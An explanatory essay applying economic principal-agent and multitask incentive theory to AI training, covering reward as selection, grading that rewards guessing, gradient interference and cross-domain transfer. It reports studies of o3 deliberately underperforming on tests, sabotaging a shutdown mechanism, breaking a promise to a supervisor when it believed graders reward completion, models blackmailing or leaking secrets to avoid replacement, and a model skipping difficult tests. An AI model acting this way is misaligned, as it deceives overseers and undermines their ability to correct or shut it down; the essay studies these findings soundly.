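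A reward in training is a number in a calculation, and a developer can multiply every reward by ten at no expense. The developer pays no wage but still pays for grading, which is the cost of measurement. The strength of the incentive still matters, but only relative to the other terms in the objective. If training maximizes reward minus β times the KL penalty, multiplying the rewards by ten favors the same model as dividing β by ten.

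Without these two constraints, the theory would recommend a moderate pay rate only if the unpaid task were worth more than the paid one. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the principal has to compensate the agent for the discomfort of working, and the best rate takes that expense into account. This is why the best rate was 0.5 in the earlier worked example, with g = 0.5 and both tasks worth 1 a unit. If rewards were free and the agent couldn't refuse, the principal in that example would care only about the total amount of work. That total is 4 units without pay, 4.67 at a rate of 1 and 6 at a rate of 3, where the agent does none of the unpaid task. The principal would therefore keep raising the rate, even though the agent would still move from the unpaid task to the paid one.

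A model has no income that could fluctuate, so it needs no extra pay for accepting risk. The rule that noisier measures call for weaker incentives also no longer applies. Noise can still reinforce bad answers by chance, but developers can reduce it by grading more answers, because the average of n independent errors, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. A systematic error, such as a grader's preference for long answers, doesn't average out. Multitask distortion remains because the conflict between tasks never depended on risk aversion.

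The owner in the example can't fine the miner for a bad discovery, a constraint called limited liability. If the owner could, a bonus of $20 and a fine of $10 would give the miner the same incentive, and his average pay would fall from $20 to $10, just enough to cover his effort. The other $10 is a rent, a payment above what the agent needs in order to accept the job. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) uses the same constraint in a model of human workers and finds that AI tools can make high effort more expensive to sustain, because they make satisfactory work so much easier. In training, a developer can assign a negative reward of any size, so the constraint and the rent both vanish. After deployment, the constraint applies again, because an AI system that owns nothing can't pay a fine.

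Workers often know their own abilities better than an employer does, and the employer may have to pay them extra, called an information rent, to reveal what they know. Developers can remove much of this advantage by testing a model thousands of times, but a model can do badly on purpose. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) discusses a test in which OpenAI's o3 learned that a high score would have an unwelcome consequence, such as the removal of some of its capabilities. The released version deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% before safety training. The problem of hidden ability therefore partly remains, even though the model gains no money by hiding it.

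The prospect of renegotiation can remove the miner's reason to work hard. Once he has done his work, he and the owner might both prefer a certain payment to an uncertain bonus, and he may slack off if he expects the owner to offer that payment. Economists also describe a ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because good results would lead the employer to raise their targets. Neither problem arises in ordinary training, because developers change rewards without asking the model and each update uses only answers the model has already given. Both could arise if a model's behavior came to depend on what it expected later training to do. The o3 test resembles the ratchet effect, since high scores lead to the unwelcome change. Hadfield and Koh also ask whether AI agents will let people alter their preferences, and cite a test in which o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down.

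Most of the results that disappear when the agent is neither paid nor averse to work concern how much a principal must pay and who gets the surplus. Multitask distortion comes instead from the agent's choice among tasks. To reject the distortion result too, supporters of this view need to show that a model doesn't choose its behavior for the sake of reward.

### Reward as selection

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues for this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). His argument begins with what reward does in an algorithm such as REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning. After the model gives an answer y to a prompt x, the algorithm changes the parameters θ by

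η·(R − b)·∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and ∇ is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and η sets the size of the step. The reward determines the size and sign of the change, so an answer that scores below the baseline becomes less likely. The formula does not require the model to represent the reward or to want it.

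Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognizing trash and grabbing it. Even if the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, it has no reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

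An obvious objection is that training should produce systems that pursue reward, because it selects systems that get a lot of it. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness as a goal. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes along with it. If a robot gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

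If Turner is right, rewards and wages should have different effects over time. A contractor who hears about a punctuality bonus in the morning can start neglecting the details that afternoon, and can return to his old habits once he hears the bonus has ended. When a developer rewrites the reward function, a model trained by the formula above changes only as updates accumulate. After training ends, it keeps the resulting behavior without further rewards.

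Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behavior directly and don't plan with a learned model of the world. The essay also leaves open what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model was pretrained on text about rewards, graders and tests, so it may reason about them from the start of reinforcement learning, which can then reinforce that reasoning. Training could also produce a model that plans toward high reward, even if the training algorithm does no planning.

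### Evidence that models reason about graders

Recent experiments suggest that this does happen. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for "metagaming" in a stage of o3's capabilities training that came before any safety training. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt. It became more common during training, in tests of both alignment and capabilities. In one test it increased even though the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. It was rare in ordinary use, where they confirmed it in about 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

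A model can reason about a grader and then ignore it, so this evidence doesn't show that reward guides behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether it does in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy read that graders reward completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the opposite. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task.

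| Version of o3 (before safety training) | Broke the promise, believing graders reward completion | Broke the promise, believing graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version had broken the promise about 87% of the time even before it read the documents, so the belief that graders reward honesty made the difference. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices. As training went on, o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the results changed comparatively little.

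These results limit how far Turner's argument applies to language models. The later version of o3 responded to news about what graders reward, much as the contractor responds to news of a bonus. The experiment doesn't show whether the model valued reward for its own sake or sought the grader's approval for some other purpose. It also doesn't show that the model bore a cost of effort. The model was less honest because it couldn't both keep the promise and complete the task. If it could have done both, believing that graders reward completion would have given it no reason to lie.

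### Incentives without self-interest

Some legal scholars reach a similar conclusion about AI agents already in use. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) accepts that agency theory helps identify problems, including unequal information, unclear authority and divided loyalty. But its usual remedies rely on the agent's self-interest. A share of the profits motivates a manager who wants money, and AI agents arguably have no such interest. Developers might be able to give them one, but an agent that cared about its own resources would then have the same conflicts of interest with its users that agency law tries to resolve.

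Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. When a customer service agent gives false information about a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation, it may lack the ability to do better. In multitask theory, by contrast, the teacher could teach essay writing but does less of it because the bonus rewards something else. Weak performance on an unmeasured task therefore doesn't show multitask distortion unless the model could have done better, or did better before the training in question. Distortion is still possible in AI, since a model can lose an ability or stop using it.

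Agency theory also figures in a dispute about catastrophic risks from AI. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that machine learning will make easily measured goals much easier to pursue than hard-to-measure ones, until people gradually lose control of society's direction. Hanson objects that this is a claim about agency failure, which the large economic literature on the subject doesn't support. Economists usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find only modest losses, and they haven't found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. He suggests that a twelve-year-old monarch isn't obviously worse off with more capable advisers. He thinks it is up to those who believe AI is different to make the case.

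However, the models behind Hanson's challenge weren't built to test it. They usually assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they exclude harmful actions that the principal failed to foresee. Very few include a principal who reasons less well than the agent. They are also brittle, because a small change in how effort affects results can completely change the best contract. Christiano's scenario also doesn't require unusually large rents, because AI systems could gain influence by accumulating ordinary ones. A commenter under Hanson's post dismisses objections of this kind as "generic excuses", since no literature can cover every combination of assumptions. That reply would be fair if the missing assumptions were minor, but the main point in dispute is how well the principal understands the agent's options. The brittleness is also a problem for anyone who wants to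 apply multitask theory to AI, because small changes in assumptions could alter that result too.

### Replies from defenders of the theory

Rauba and colleagues defend the assumption that agents maximize something with the familiar argument that agents behave as if they do. They argue that the assumption fits language models better than people, because developers explicitly train the models to optimize objectives. When one model assigns work to others, they propose analyzing the system as a principal-agent problem if the models have different information and conflicting goals. The first condition is easy to meet, since each model has its own prompt and limited memory of the task. As evidence for the second, they cite tests in which models blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when there was no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

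Rauba and colleagues thus base their argument on conflicting goals and do not claim that models dislike work. They also admit that a contract is "ill-defined" for a language model. But their gold mine example depends on the miner disliking hard work. If he did not mind it, he would have no reason to shirk even on a fixed wage, and the owner would have no reason to offer a bonus. The general framework may therefore apply to AI even if its best-known results do not.

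The "as if" defense also cannot predict multitask distortion on its own. A maximizer with no costs and no limits shared between tasks is indifferent to the unrewarded task, so a defender of the theory must add some competition between the tasks to predict neglect. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* is more cautious about the agent's motives. It treats a contract as an incentive only if the agent's behavior can respond to it, and proposes to measure the response instead of assuming it.

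Other defenders apply the theory to the company behind the model. *Teaming Up with AI* assumes that an AI agent maximizes the user's payment minus the cost of the work, and concedes that this partly conflates AI agents with their providers. The assumption is natural for a provider, because computing costs money. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), for example, the paid party chooses a model and the number of tokens to use. A provider can also refuse a contract or secretly use a cheaper model. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the user can sometimes pay to inspect which model did the work. If the inspection is affordable and reveals the model, it removes the moral hazard. It can also benefit the provider, because an expensive model may be worth buying only when the buyer can verify its use. These applications keep nearly all of the employment framework,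 but they describe a relationship between a customer and a firm and don't explain what a reward does to a model during training.

### Why unmeasured qualities would suffer

A model's lack of pay and of reluctance to work does not rule out multitask distortion, in which rewarding one quality harms another. Training can establish a harmful habit in a model that neither seeks reward nor dislikes work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their research, Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult software tests so that the computer skips them. The model can do this from habit, without reasoning about rewards.

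Selection is a possible explanation. Suppose a model explains its reasoning clearly in half of its answers and tersely in the other half, and training keeps only the correct answers. If 50% of the clear answers and 70% of the terse ones are correct, clear answers make up 42% of those kept. With the two percentages reversed, their share rises to 58%, and with equal percentages it stays at 50%. The reward does not depend on clarity in any of these cases, so the share of clear answers changes only if they happen to be correct more or less often than terse ones.

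These three cases correspond to substitute, complementary and independent tasks in the economic theory, although they involve no cost of effort. C12 is replaced by the statistical relationship between the rewarded and unrewarded qualities among the answers the model already gives. A model is neither paid nor averse to work, but that doesn't determine whether this relationship is positive or negative.

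## The view that only the theory of flawed measures carries over

Economists have another explanation of why incentive pay goes wrong, and it doesn't require tasks to compete for effort. The agent's actions may affect the performance measure differently from how they affect the principal's benefit. Pay then encourages the agent to do whatever raises the measure, whether or not it helps the principal. On a middle view, this part of the theory applies to AI, but the part about competing efforts does not. The grades a developer gives a model can differ from what the developer wants even if the model has unlimited resources and no aversion to work.

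George Baker set out the idea in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992). In his model, the agent learns before acting how much its effort would help the principal and how much it would raise the measure, and one can be high when the other is low. For example, a salesperson on a revenue commission works hardest in the weeks when deep discounts sell the most goods, though the firm may earn the least per sale in those weeks. Holmstrom and Milgrom credit Baker with the point that this mismatch creates an incentive problem even for a risk-neutral agent, because the principal can't observe the true benefit well enough to pay for it.

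### Value and measure as directions

Suppose an agent chooses amounts a1 and a2 of two actions. The principal's benefit and the measure are

V = d1·a1 + d2·a2, P = y1·a1 + y2·a2 + noise

The vector d = (d1, d2) lists how much one more unit of each action adds to the value, and y = (y1, y2) lists how much it adds to the measure. If the two vectors point the same way, anything that raises the measure raises the value in proportion. The wider the angle between them, the more the measure distorts. *Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations* (Feltham and Xie, 1994) introduced this setup. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) reduced the quality of a measure to two numbers, its distortion and its risk.

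Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows how the angle reduces the surplus, which is the principal's benefit minus the agent's cost. The agent's cost of effort is ½(a1² + a2²), and pay is s for each unit of the measure. The agent sets the marginal cost of each effort equal to its marginal pay, so a1 = s·y1 and a2 = s·y2. The efforts therefore point in the direction of the measure, and the pay rate determines only their size. If the agent is risk-neutral and the principal chooses the best rate, the surplus is the highest possible surplus multiplied by the squared cosine of the angle.

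With a value of (1, 1) and a measure of (1, 0), the best rate is 1. The agent does one unit of the first action and none of the second, which produces a value of 1 at a cost of ½, for a surplus of ½. A perfect measure would lead to one unit of each action and a surplus of 1. The angle between the value and the measure is 45 degrees, and its squared cosine is ½.

The cost interaction C12 is zero in this example. The agent neglects the second action only because that action earns nothing, and there is no unpaid effort for the incentive to reduce.

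If the agent is risk-averse, Budde multiplies the surplus by another factor, which falls as the noise in the measure rises. In training, the angle matters more than this factor because developers can average out most random noise. Feltham and Xie also allow several measures, whose distortions can offset one another. For example, the measures (1, 0) and (1, 2) both distort, but their sum, (2, 2), points in the same direction as the value.

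### Where effort cost still matters

These models do include a cost of effort, which limits how much effort the agent makes and also affects how the agent divides it between the two actions. The agent's efforts follow the measure exactly only because the two actions are equally costly and independent.

Budde shows this with a more general cost function, in which effort on one action can lower or raise the cost of the other. In his example, the principal values only the first action, the measure is (1, 1), and the actions are complements. The measure captures three quarters of the possible surplus, although the 45-degree angle between it and the principal's objective suggests half. Because each action lowers the cost of the other, even the ideal plan includes some of the second. Budde concludes that a measure's alignment with the principal's objective matters only so far as it brings the agent's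 actions closer to the ideal ones.

Anyone who applies the geometry to AI therefore has to say what replaces effort cost in setting both the distance and the direction of movement. The number and size of the training updates, along with any KL penalty, can set the distance. The direction depends on how the model's parameters connect its qualities, and an unrewarded quality will not necessarily stay the same.

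### Improvement without effort

The simplest effort-free version assumes that the qualities are independent, that training moves them in the direction of the measure, and that there is no cost or shared limit. The table compares this version with Budde's model for a value of (1, 1), after training has moved the qualities by twice the measure's vector.

| Measure | Angle with value | Share of possible surplus in the economic model | Change in the two qualities without effort | Change in value |
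|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0° | 100% | (+2, +2) | +4 |
| (1, 0.5) | 18° | 90% | (+2, +1) | +3 |
| (1, 0) | 45° | 50% | (+2, 0) | +2 |
| (1, −0.5) | 72° | 10% | (+2, −1) | +1 |
| (1, −1) | 90° | 0% | (+2, −2) | 0 |

Improving along (1, 0) leaves the second quality unchanged. In the economic model, the principal loses half the surplus this way, but only in the sense that the second quality could have improved and didn't. Improving along (1, −0.5) lowers the second quality, because the measure gives it negative weight. Total value still rises in that row because the first quality gains more than the second loses. It would fall only if the angle were more than 90 degrees.

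Without scarcity, a quality that the measure doesn't reward falls only if the measure penalizes it or training lowers it by accident. Such accidents can happen because the same parameters affect many qualities. If each unit of improvement in the first quality lowered the second by 0.3, training on (1, 0) would change the two by +2 and −0.6. Some models refuse fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, which may be an example. We can't predict from the geometry of value and measure whether such drift will be good or bad.

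A fixed budget leads to a different prediction. Suppose the model begins with 5 units of each quality and the total can't exceed 10. The second quality then falls to zero even under (1, 0.5), a measure that rewards both, because a unit of budget adds twice as much to the score when it goes to the first. If output grows only with the square root of the resources, as in the earlier examples based on Wang and Huang's model, the second quality keeps 2 units of the budget, still fewer than the original 5. Without a budget, the second quality would improve. Developers could therefore test between the two views by rewarding two qualities unequally and checking whether the less rewarded one declines.

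The views also differ on whether more resources would help. In Wang and Huang's model, more resources improve every quality if the weights stay the same. But if the problem is a measure with weights (1, −0.5), a larger AI model that optimizes it more effectively will lower the second quality further.

Both vectors describe marginal effects, so the angle between them can change as training proceeds. A grader may prefer longer answers however long they already are, but more detail improves an answer of 50 words and probably not one of 2,000. A measure nearly aligned with the value at first can therefore point away from it later. The middle view also risks explaining too much, since anyone can say after the fact that a quality declined because the measure must have penalized it. To test the view, researchers need to work out the penalty from the grading rule before they train the model, as they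 can for guessing.

### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

Suppose a test question asks for a date and awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. Guessing a date takes no more work than saying "I don't know", so this result doesn't depend on any cost of effort. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response on any test scored this way, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

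The rule in effect penalizes honesty, as in the (1, −0.5) row of the table. A false answer and an honest admission of ignorance earn the same score, but each admission gives up the chance of a lucky guess. A defender of the finite-resource view could rightly call this competition, since one answer can't both name a date and admit ignorance. But no budget is involved, and a model with ten times the computation would face the same choice.

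Training can produce the habit of guessing even in a model that has no desires. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" in half of its attempts at a question and guesses in the other half, and a fifth of the guesses are right. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, the average reward is 0.1. If training uses that average as the baseline, the admissions always score below it and become less likely, while the guesses score above it on average and become more likely.

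Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty, though such a response may still score below a fair answer that contains falsehoods. They argue that developers optimize their models for such benchmarks, which encourages guessing. A model that never guessed would score lower than an otherwise similar one that always guessed when unsure.

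They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering then beats abstaining when

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect to lose a point by answering, so it does better to abstain.

Their argument about benchmarks is theoretical, but *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It adds a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Across several models and datasets, changing this reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. Moderate rewards greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. This supports the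 middle view because the reward for abstaining is part of the measure, not of the model's resources.

Besides grading, pretraining also causes false answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that it produces some even when the text contains no errors. Birthdays follow no pattern from which a model could infer them, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could reduce these errors by teaching the model to abstain, but right-or-wrong grading discourages abstaining.

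### Guessing rates in current models

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures guessing with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual questions that models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A separate net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

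In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's models guess much less. *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, gave a rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon in October, up from 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

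A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which implies that it answers about 12% of questions incorrectly. That is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right, so it still often guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but on fewer questions.

These rates alone do not show that grading causes guessing. The developers of all these models compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet the rates range from 4% to 59%, so something else must differ, perhaps the rewards each company uses in private. Settings chosen after training may also matter. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports results for Carbon with high reasoning, while the test's page lists a 4% rate for Carbon at medium effort.

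Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI may have changed its grading, the training data or the model itself. Isolating the effect of grading requires training copies of one model under different grading rules.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

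One model can have higher accuracy than another but a lower net score. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first leaves the other 40 unanswered, so its accuracy is 60% and its net score is 60. The second guesses on all 40 and, on average, gets 10 right and 30 wrong, so its accuracy is 70% but its net score is 40.

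Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use reversals of this kind to define when a proxy reward is hackable. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. They prove that when every policy is available, including those that act at random, only two sorts of proxy are unhackable. One ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and the other is trivial because it gives every policy the same score. (The theorem leaves aside true rewards that are themselves trivial.)

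A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so a reward function is a vector of weights, much like Baker's measure. Unless two such vectors point in the same direction, some change in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. For example, if the value has weights (1, 1) and the measure has weights (1, 0), a change of (+1, −2) raises the measure by 1 and lowers the value by 1.

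The proof requires that outcomes can change in every direction, which may not be true for a short list of policies. If the only possible outcomes were (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 3), the measure with weights (1, 0) would tie the last two but never reverse a ranking. It would be unhackable even though it doesn't match the true reward, but training on it might still produce the worse of the tied outcomes.

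The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will make it or that the harm would be large. In the effort-free example, the measure (1, 0) is hackable, yet training moves along (1, 0) and value rises at every step. A fixed budget could make training harmful, because the first quality could then grow only if the second shrank. For guessing, the grading rule is enough to make training harmful without a fixed budget. Whenever a model has less than an even chance of being right, guessing instead of admitting that it doesn't know raises its expected accuracy but lowers its expected net score.

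## Whether tasks compete for anything during training

It matters whether training has a fixed budget, because a fixed budget would make many otherwise harmless measures harmful. Three things are scarce in training: the model's parameters, the updates that change them, and the developer's supply of examples, graders and computing time.

### Room in the parameters

A model stores what it learns in its parameters, which have limited capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this limit by training models on random data, which a model can predict only by memorizing. As the dataset grew, the amount memorized leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. The figure depends on the test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to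 Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.78 bits for random labels. By these estimates, a model with 8 billion parameters could memorize roughly 0.8 to 3.6 gigabytes.

Reinforcement learning adds little to what a model has to store. In the compositional reasoning experiment described earlier, a program marked 19,200 answers right or wrong, so the marks carried at most 19,200 bits. Even a small model can store that much. If tasks compete for storage, they probably do so mainly during pretraining.

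In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) analyze a simplified setting in which a mixture of tasks competes for the limited number of features a network can hold, its width. They prove that the best network keeps the features with the highest utility, which is how often the feature's task appears in the data multiplied by how much the feature matters to that task.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and that within each task the importance of successive features falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. Multiplying importance by the task's share of the data gives the common task's first five features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's best feature a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features learns nothing about the rare task, while one with room for five learns its main feature. Such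 a network is the closest counterpart in training to Wang and Huang's agent with a finite budget.

Huang and colleagues then pretrained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with invented tasks inserted. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. The researchers also measured how much the updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction needed for an invented task. The overlap was 0.10 ± 0.09 in a model with 20 million parameters and almost exactly zero in one with 1 billion.

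Languages are a more natural example. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) estimate from 774 training runs that a developer who wants to quadruple the number of languages a model handles, without worsening its performance in any of them, needs 1.4 times as many parameters. They also need 32% less text per language, because the languages help one another. Adding languages hurts larger models less.

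If tasks compete mainly for parameters, neglect should therefore fade as models grow.

### How a step on one task changes another

Tasks can also interfere in a model with plenty of room, because every update changes parameters that other tasks use. Let L1 and L2 be the losses on two tasks, the quantities that training tries to lower. (In reinforcement learning, the loss is the average reward with a minus sign.) The gradients g1 and g2 are the directions in which these losses rise fastest. A training step of size η on task 1 moves the parameters from θ to θ − η·g1. For a small step, the change in task 2's loss is

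L2(θ − η·g1) − L2(θ) ≈ −η·(g1·g2)

The inner product g1·g2 multiplies the matching components of the two gradients and adds the results. With g1 = (1, 0) and g2 = (−0.5, 0.87), the inner product is −0.5. A step of size 0.1 down task 1's gradient then lowers task 1's loss by 0.1 but raises task 2's loss by 0.05, an effect called gradient interference.

The inner product corresponds to the cost interaction C12 in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, but with the opposite sign. The tasks are substitutes when the product is negative, complements when it is positive, and independent when it is zero. Like C12, the product is the same whichever task comes first.

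The comparison fails in two ways. First, C12 matters because a teacher takes it into account when she divides her time, but no one makes such a choice during training. Second, if task 2 has no reward, the algorithm never computes g2, so it takes the step on task 1 however much that worsens performance on task 2.

The inner product also describes only one point in training, and its sign can change after the next step. *One Step, One Lead* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 repetitions of a test in which an update on one domain could damage another. The gradients were aligned in nine repetitions, some of which still showed substantial damage. Across all 16, the correlation between alignment and damage was only −0.19. A measure of how far one update undid the previous update's effect on the model's outputs had a stronger correlation with damage, 0.40, though with so few repetitions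 the true value could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.69.

When developers reward both tasks, conflicting gradients need not harm either. In the example, a step along g1 + g2 lowers each loss by about 0.05, so both tasks improve at half the speed. But if task 1's gradient is three times as long, (3, 0), the combined step lowers task 1's loss by 0.75 and raises task 2's by 0.05, even though the developer rewards task 2 as well. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* that some tasks do produce much larger gradients in reinforcement learning. The model didn't necessarily learn more on these tasks, and differences in reward didn't explain the imbalance. The division of updates among tasks may therefore reflect neither the developer's priorities nor any interest of the model's.

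A reward also has less effect on training as the model succeeds, because once every answer to a prompt is correct, there is nothing left to reinforce. *Enough is as good as a feast* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that updates shrink in this way as training converges. Under a piece rate, by contrast, a worker earns as much for the thousandth piece as for the first.

### Attempts to remove the conflict

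In 2020 Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed a remedy called gradient surgery. When two gradients conflict, the algorithm removes from each the part that points against the other, then adds the results. In the example with equally long gradients, the result points in the same direction as the plain sum but is 1.5 times as long, so using the plain sum with a larger step size would have had the same effect. Surgery changes the direction only when the gradients differ in length or there are more than two tasks. In 2022 Vitaly Kurin and colleagues compared several such methods with a plain sum of the losses and found that the sum did about as well or better, provided it was used with standard techniques for stabilizing training.

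Cai, Liang and colleagues report better results for language models in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026). They trained models on mathematics, rewarding correct answers, and on general conversation, graded by a reward model. The gradients from the two domains often conflicted. Compared with plain mixing, applying gradient surgery separately to each component of the network raised the average score from 40.4 to 44.9 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and from 25.9 to 30.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen, most of the gain was in conversation, where the average rose from 38.0 to 50.6, while mathematics rose only from 58.9 to 60.0. The plain mixture gave the two domains equal shares, so better weighting might have closed part of the gap. But a mixture with 90% mathematics still did worse at mathematics than training on mathematics alone.

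### Which domains help each other

Whether training on one task helps or hurts another depends on the pair. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, separately and in pairs. The table gives the change in average score from the pretrained model, in percentage points.

| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
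|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.0 | −3.2 | +13.4 |
| Programming | −3.3 | +6.5 | +13.5 |
| Puzzles | +7.0 | +3.9 | +52.9 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | +27.2 | −22.6 | +40.7 |
| Mathematics and programming | +24.7 | +7.6 | +16.3 |
| Puzzles and programming | +9.6 | +7.4 | +46.1 |

Mathematics and puzzles behave like complements, since training on either improves performance on the other. Mathematics and programming look like mild substitutes when trained separately, but programming performance is slightly better after training on both than after training on programming alone.

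The most surprising result is that training on mathematics and puzzles together lowered programming by 22.6 points. Mathematics alone lowered it by 3.2 points and puzzles alone raised it by 3.9, so adding the separate effects would predict almost no change. The effects of paying for several tasks also add up in the economic theory's worked example, but no fixed table of interactions between pairs of tasks could predict this fall.

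Some of the apparent losses reflect the prompt format used in testing rather than lost skill. After training on one type of puzzle, the model's score on MBPP, a test of short Python programs, fell from 64.8 to 51.8. When Li and colleagues put the questions in a different prompt format, the trained model scored 64.4. The size of the loss also depends on the model's starting point. Training on an arithmetic game cut the pretrained model's programming average from 67.5 to 29.6, but a version that had already learned to follow instructions fell only from 72.9 to 70.5.

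Later experiments that started from models with such earlier training found much less interference. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters that had first learned from 14 million example answers. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised its score on a difficult science test from 42.7 to 58.5, while training on science raised it to 53.8. Training on instruction following also improved mathematics. Training on any of the other four domains left the model's use of software tools almost unchanged, but a model trained on all five domains scored slightly higher on tool use than one trained only on that, 60.7 against 59.1.

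*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The researchers trained a small model on one of four subjects (mathematics, science, logic or programming) and tested it on the other three. On average, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores in the untrained subjects by 5.1 points, while reinforcement learning raised them by 2.3. Reinforcement learning raised scores in ten of the 12 combinations of trained and untrained subject, and the only loss was 0.4 points.

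Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the geometry of the updates. Reinforcement learning here compares answers to the same prompt, which cancels what their gradients share and leaves small updates that are almost perpendicular across domains. This explains why the domains didn't interfere, but not why they helped each other. If the updates were fully independent, training on mathematics would not change science scores, yet they rose by 7.6 points. Either the small remaining overlaps matter a great deal, or the first-order formula misses most of what happens over a long training run.

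A model's pretraining data may affect which domains benefit from training on other domains. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models on six domains. Models improved readily at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining data, when trained on other domains. Performance on logic, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables improved meaningfully only when models were trained on the same domain.

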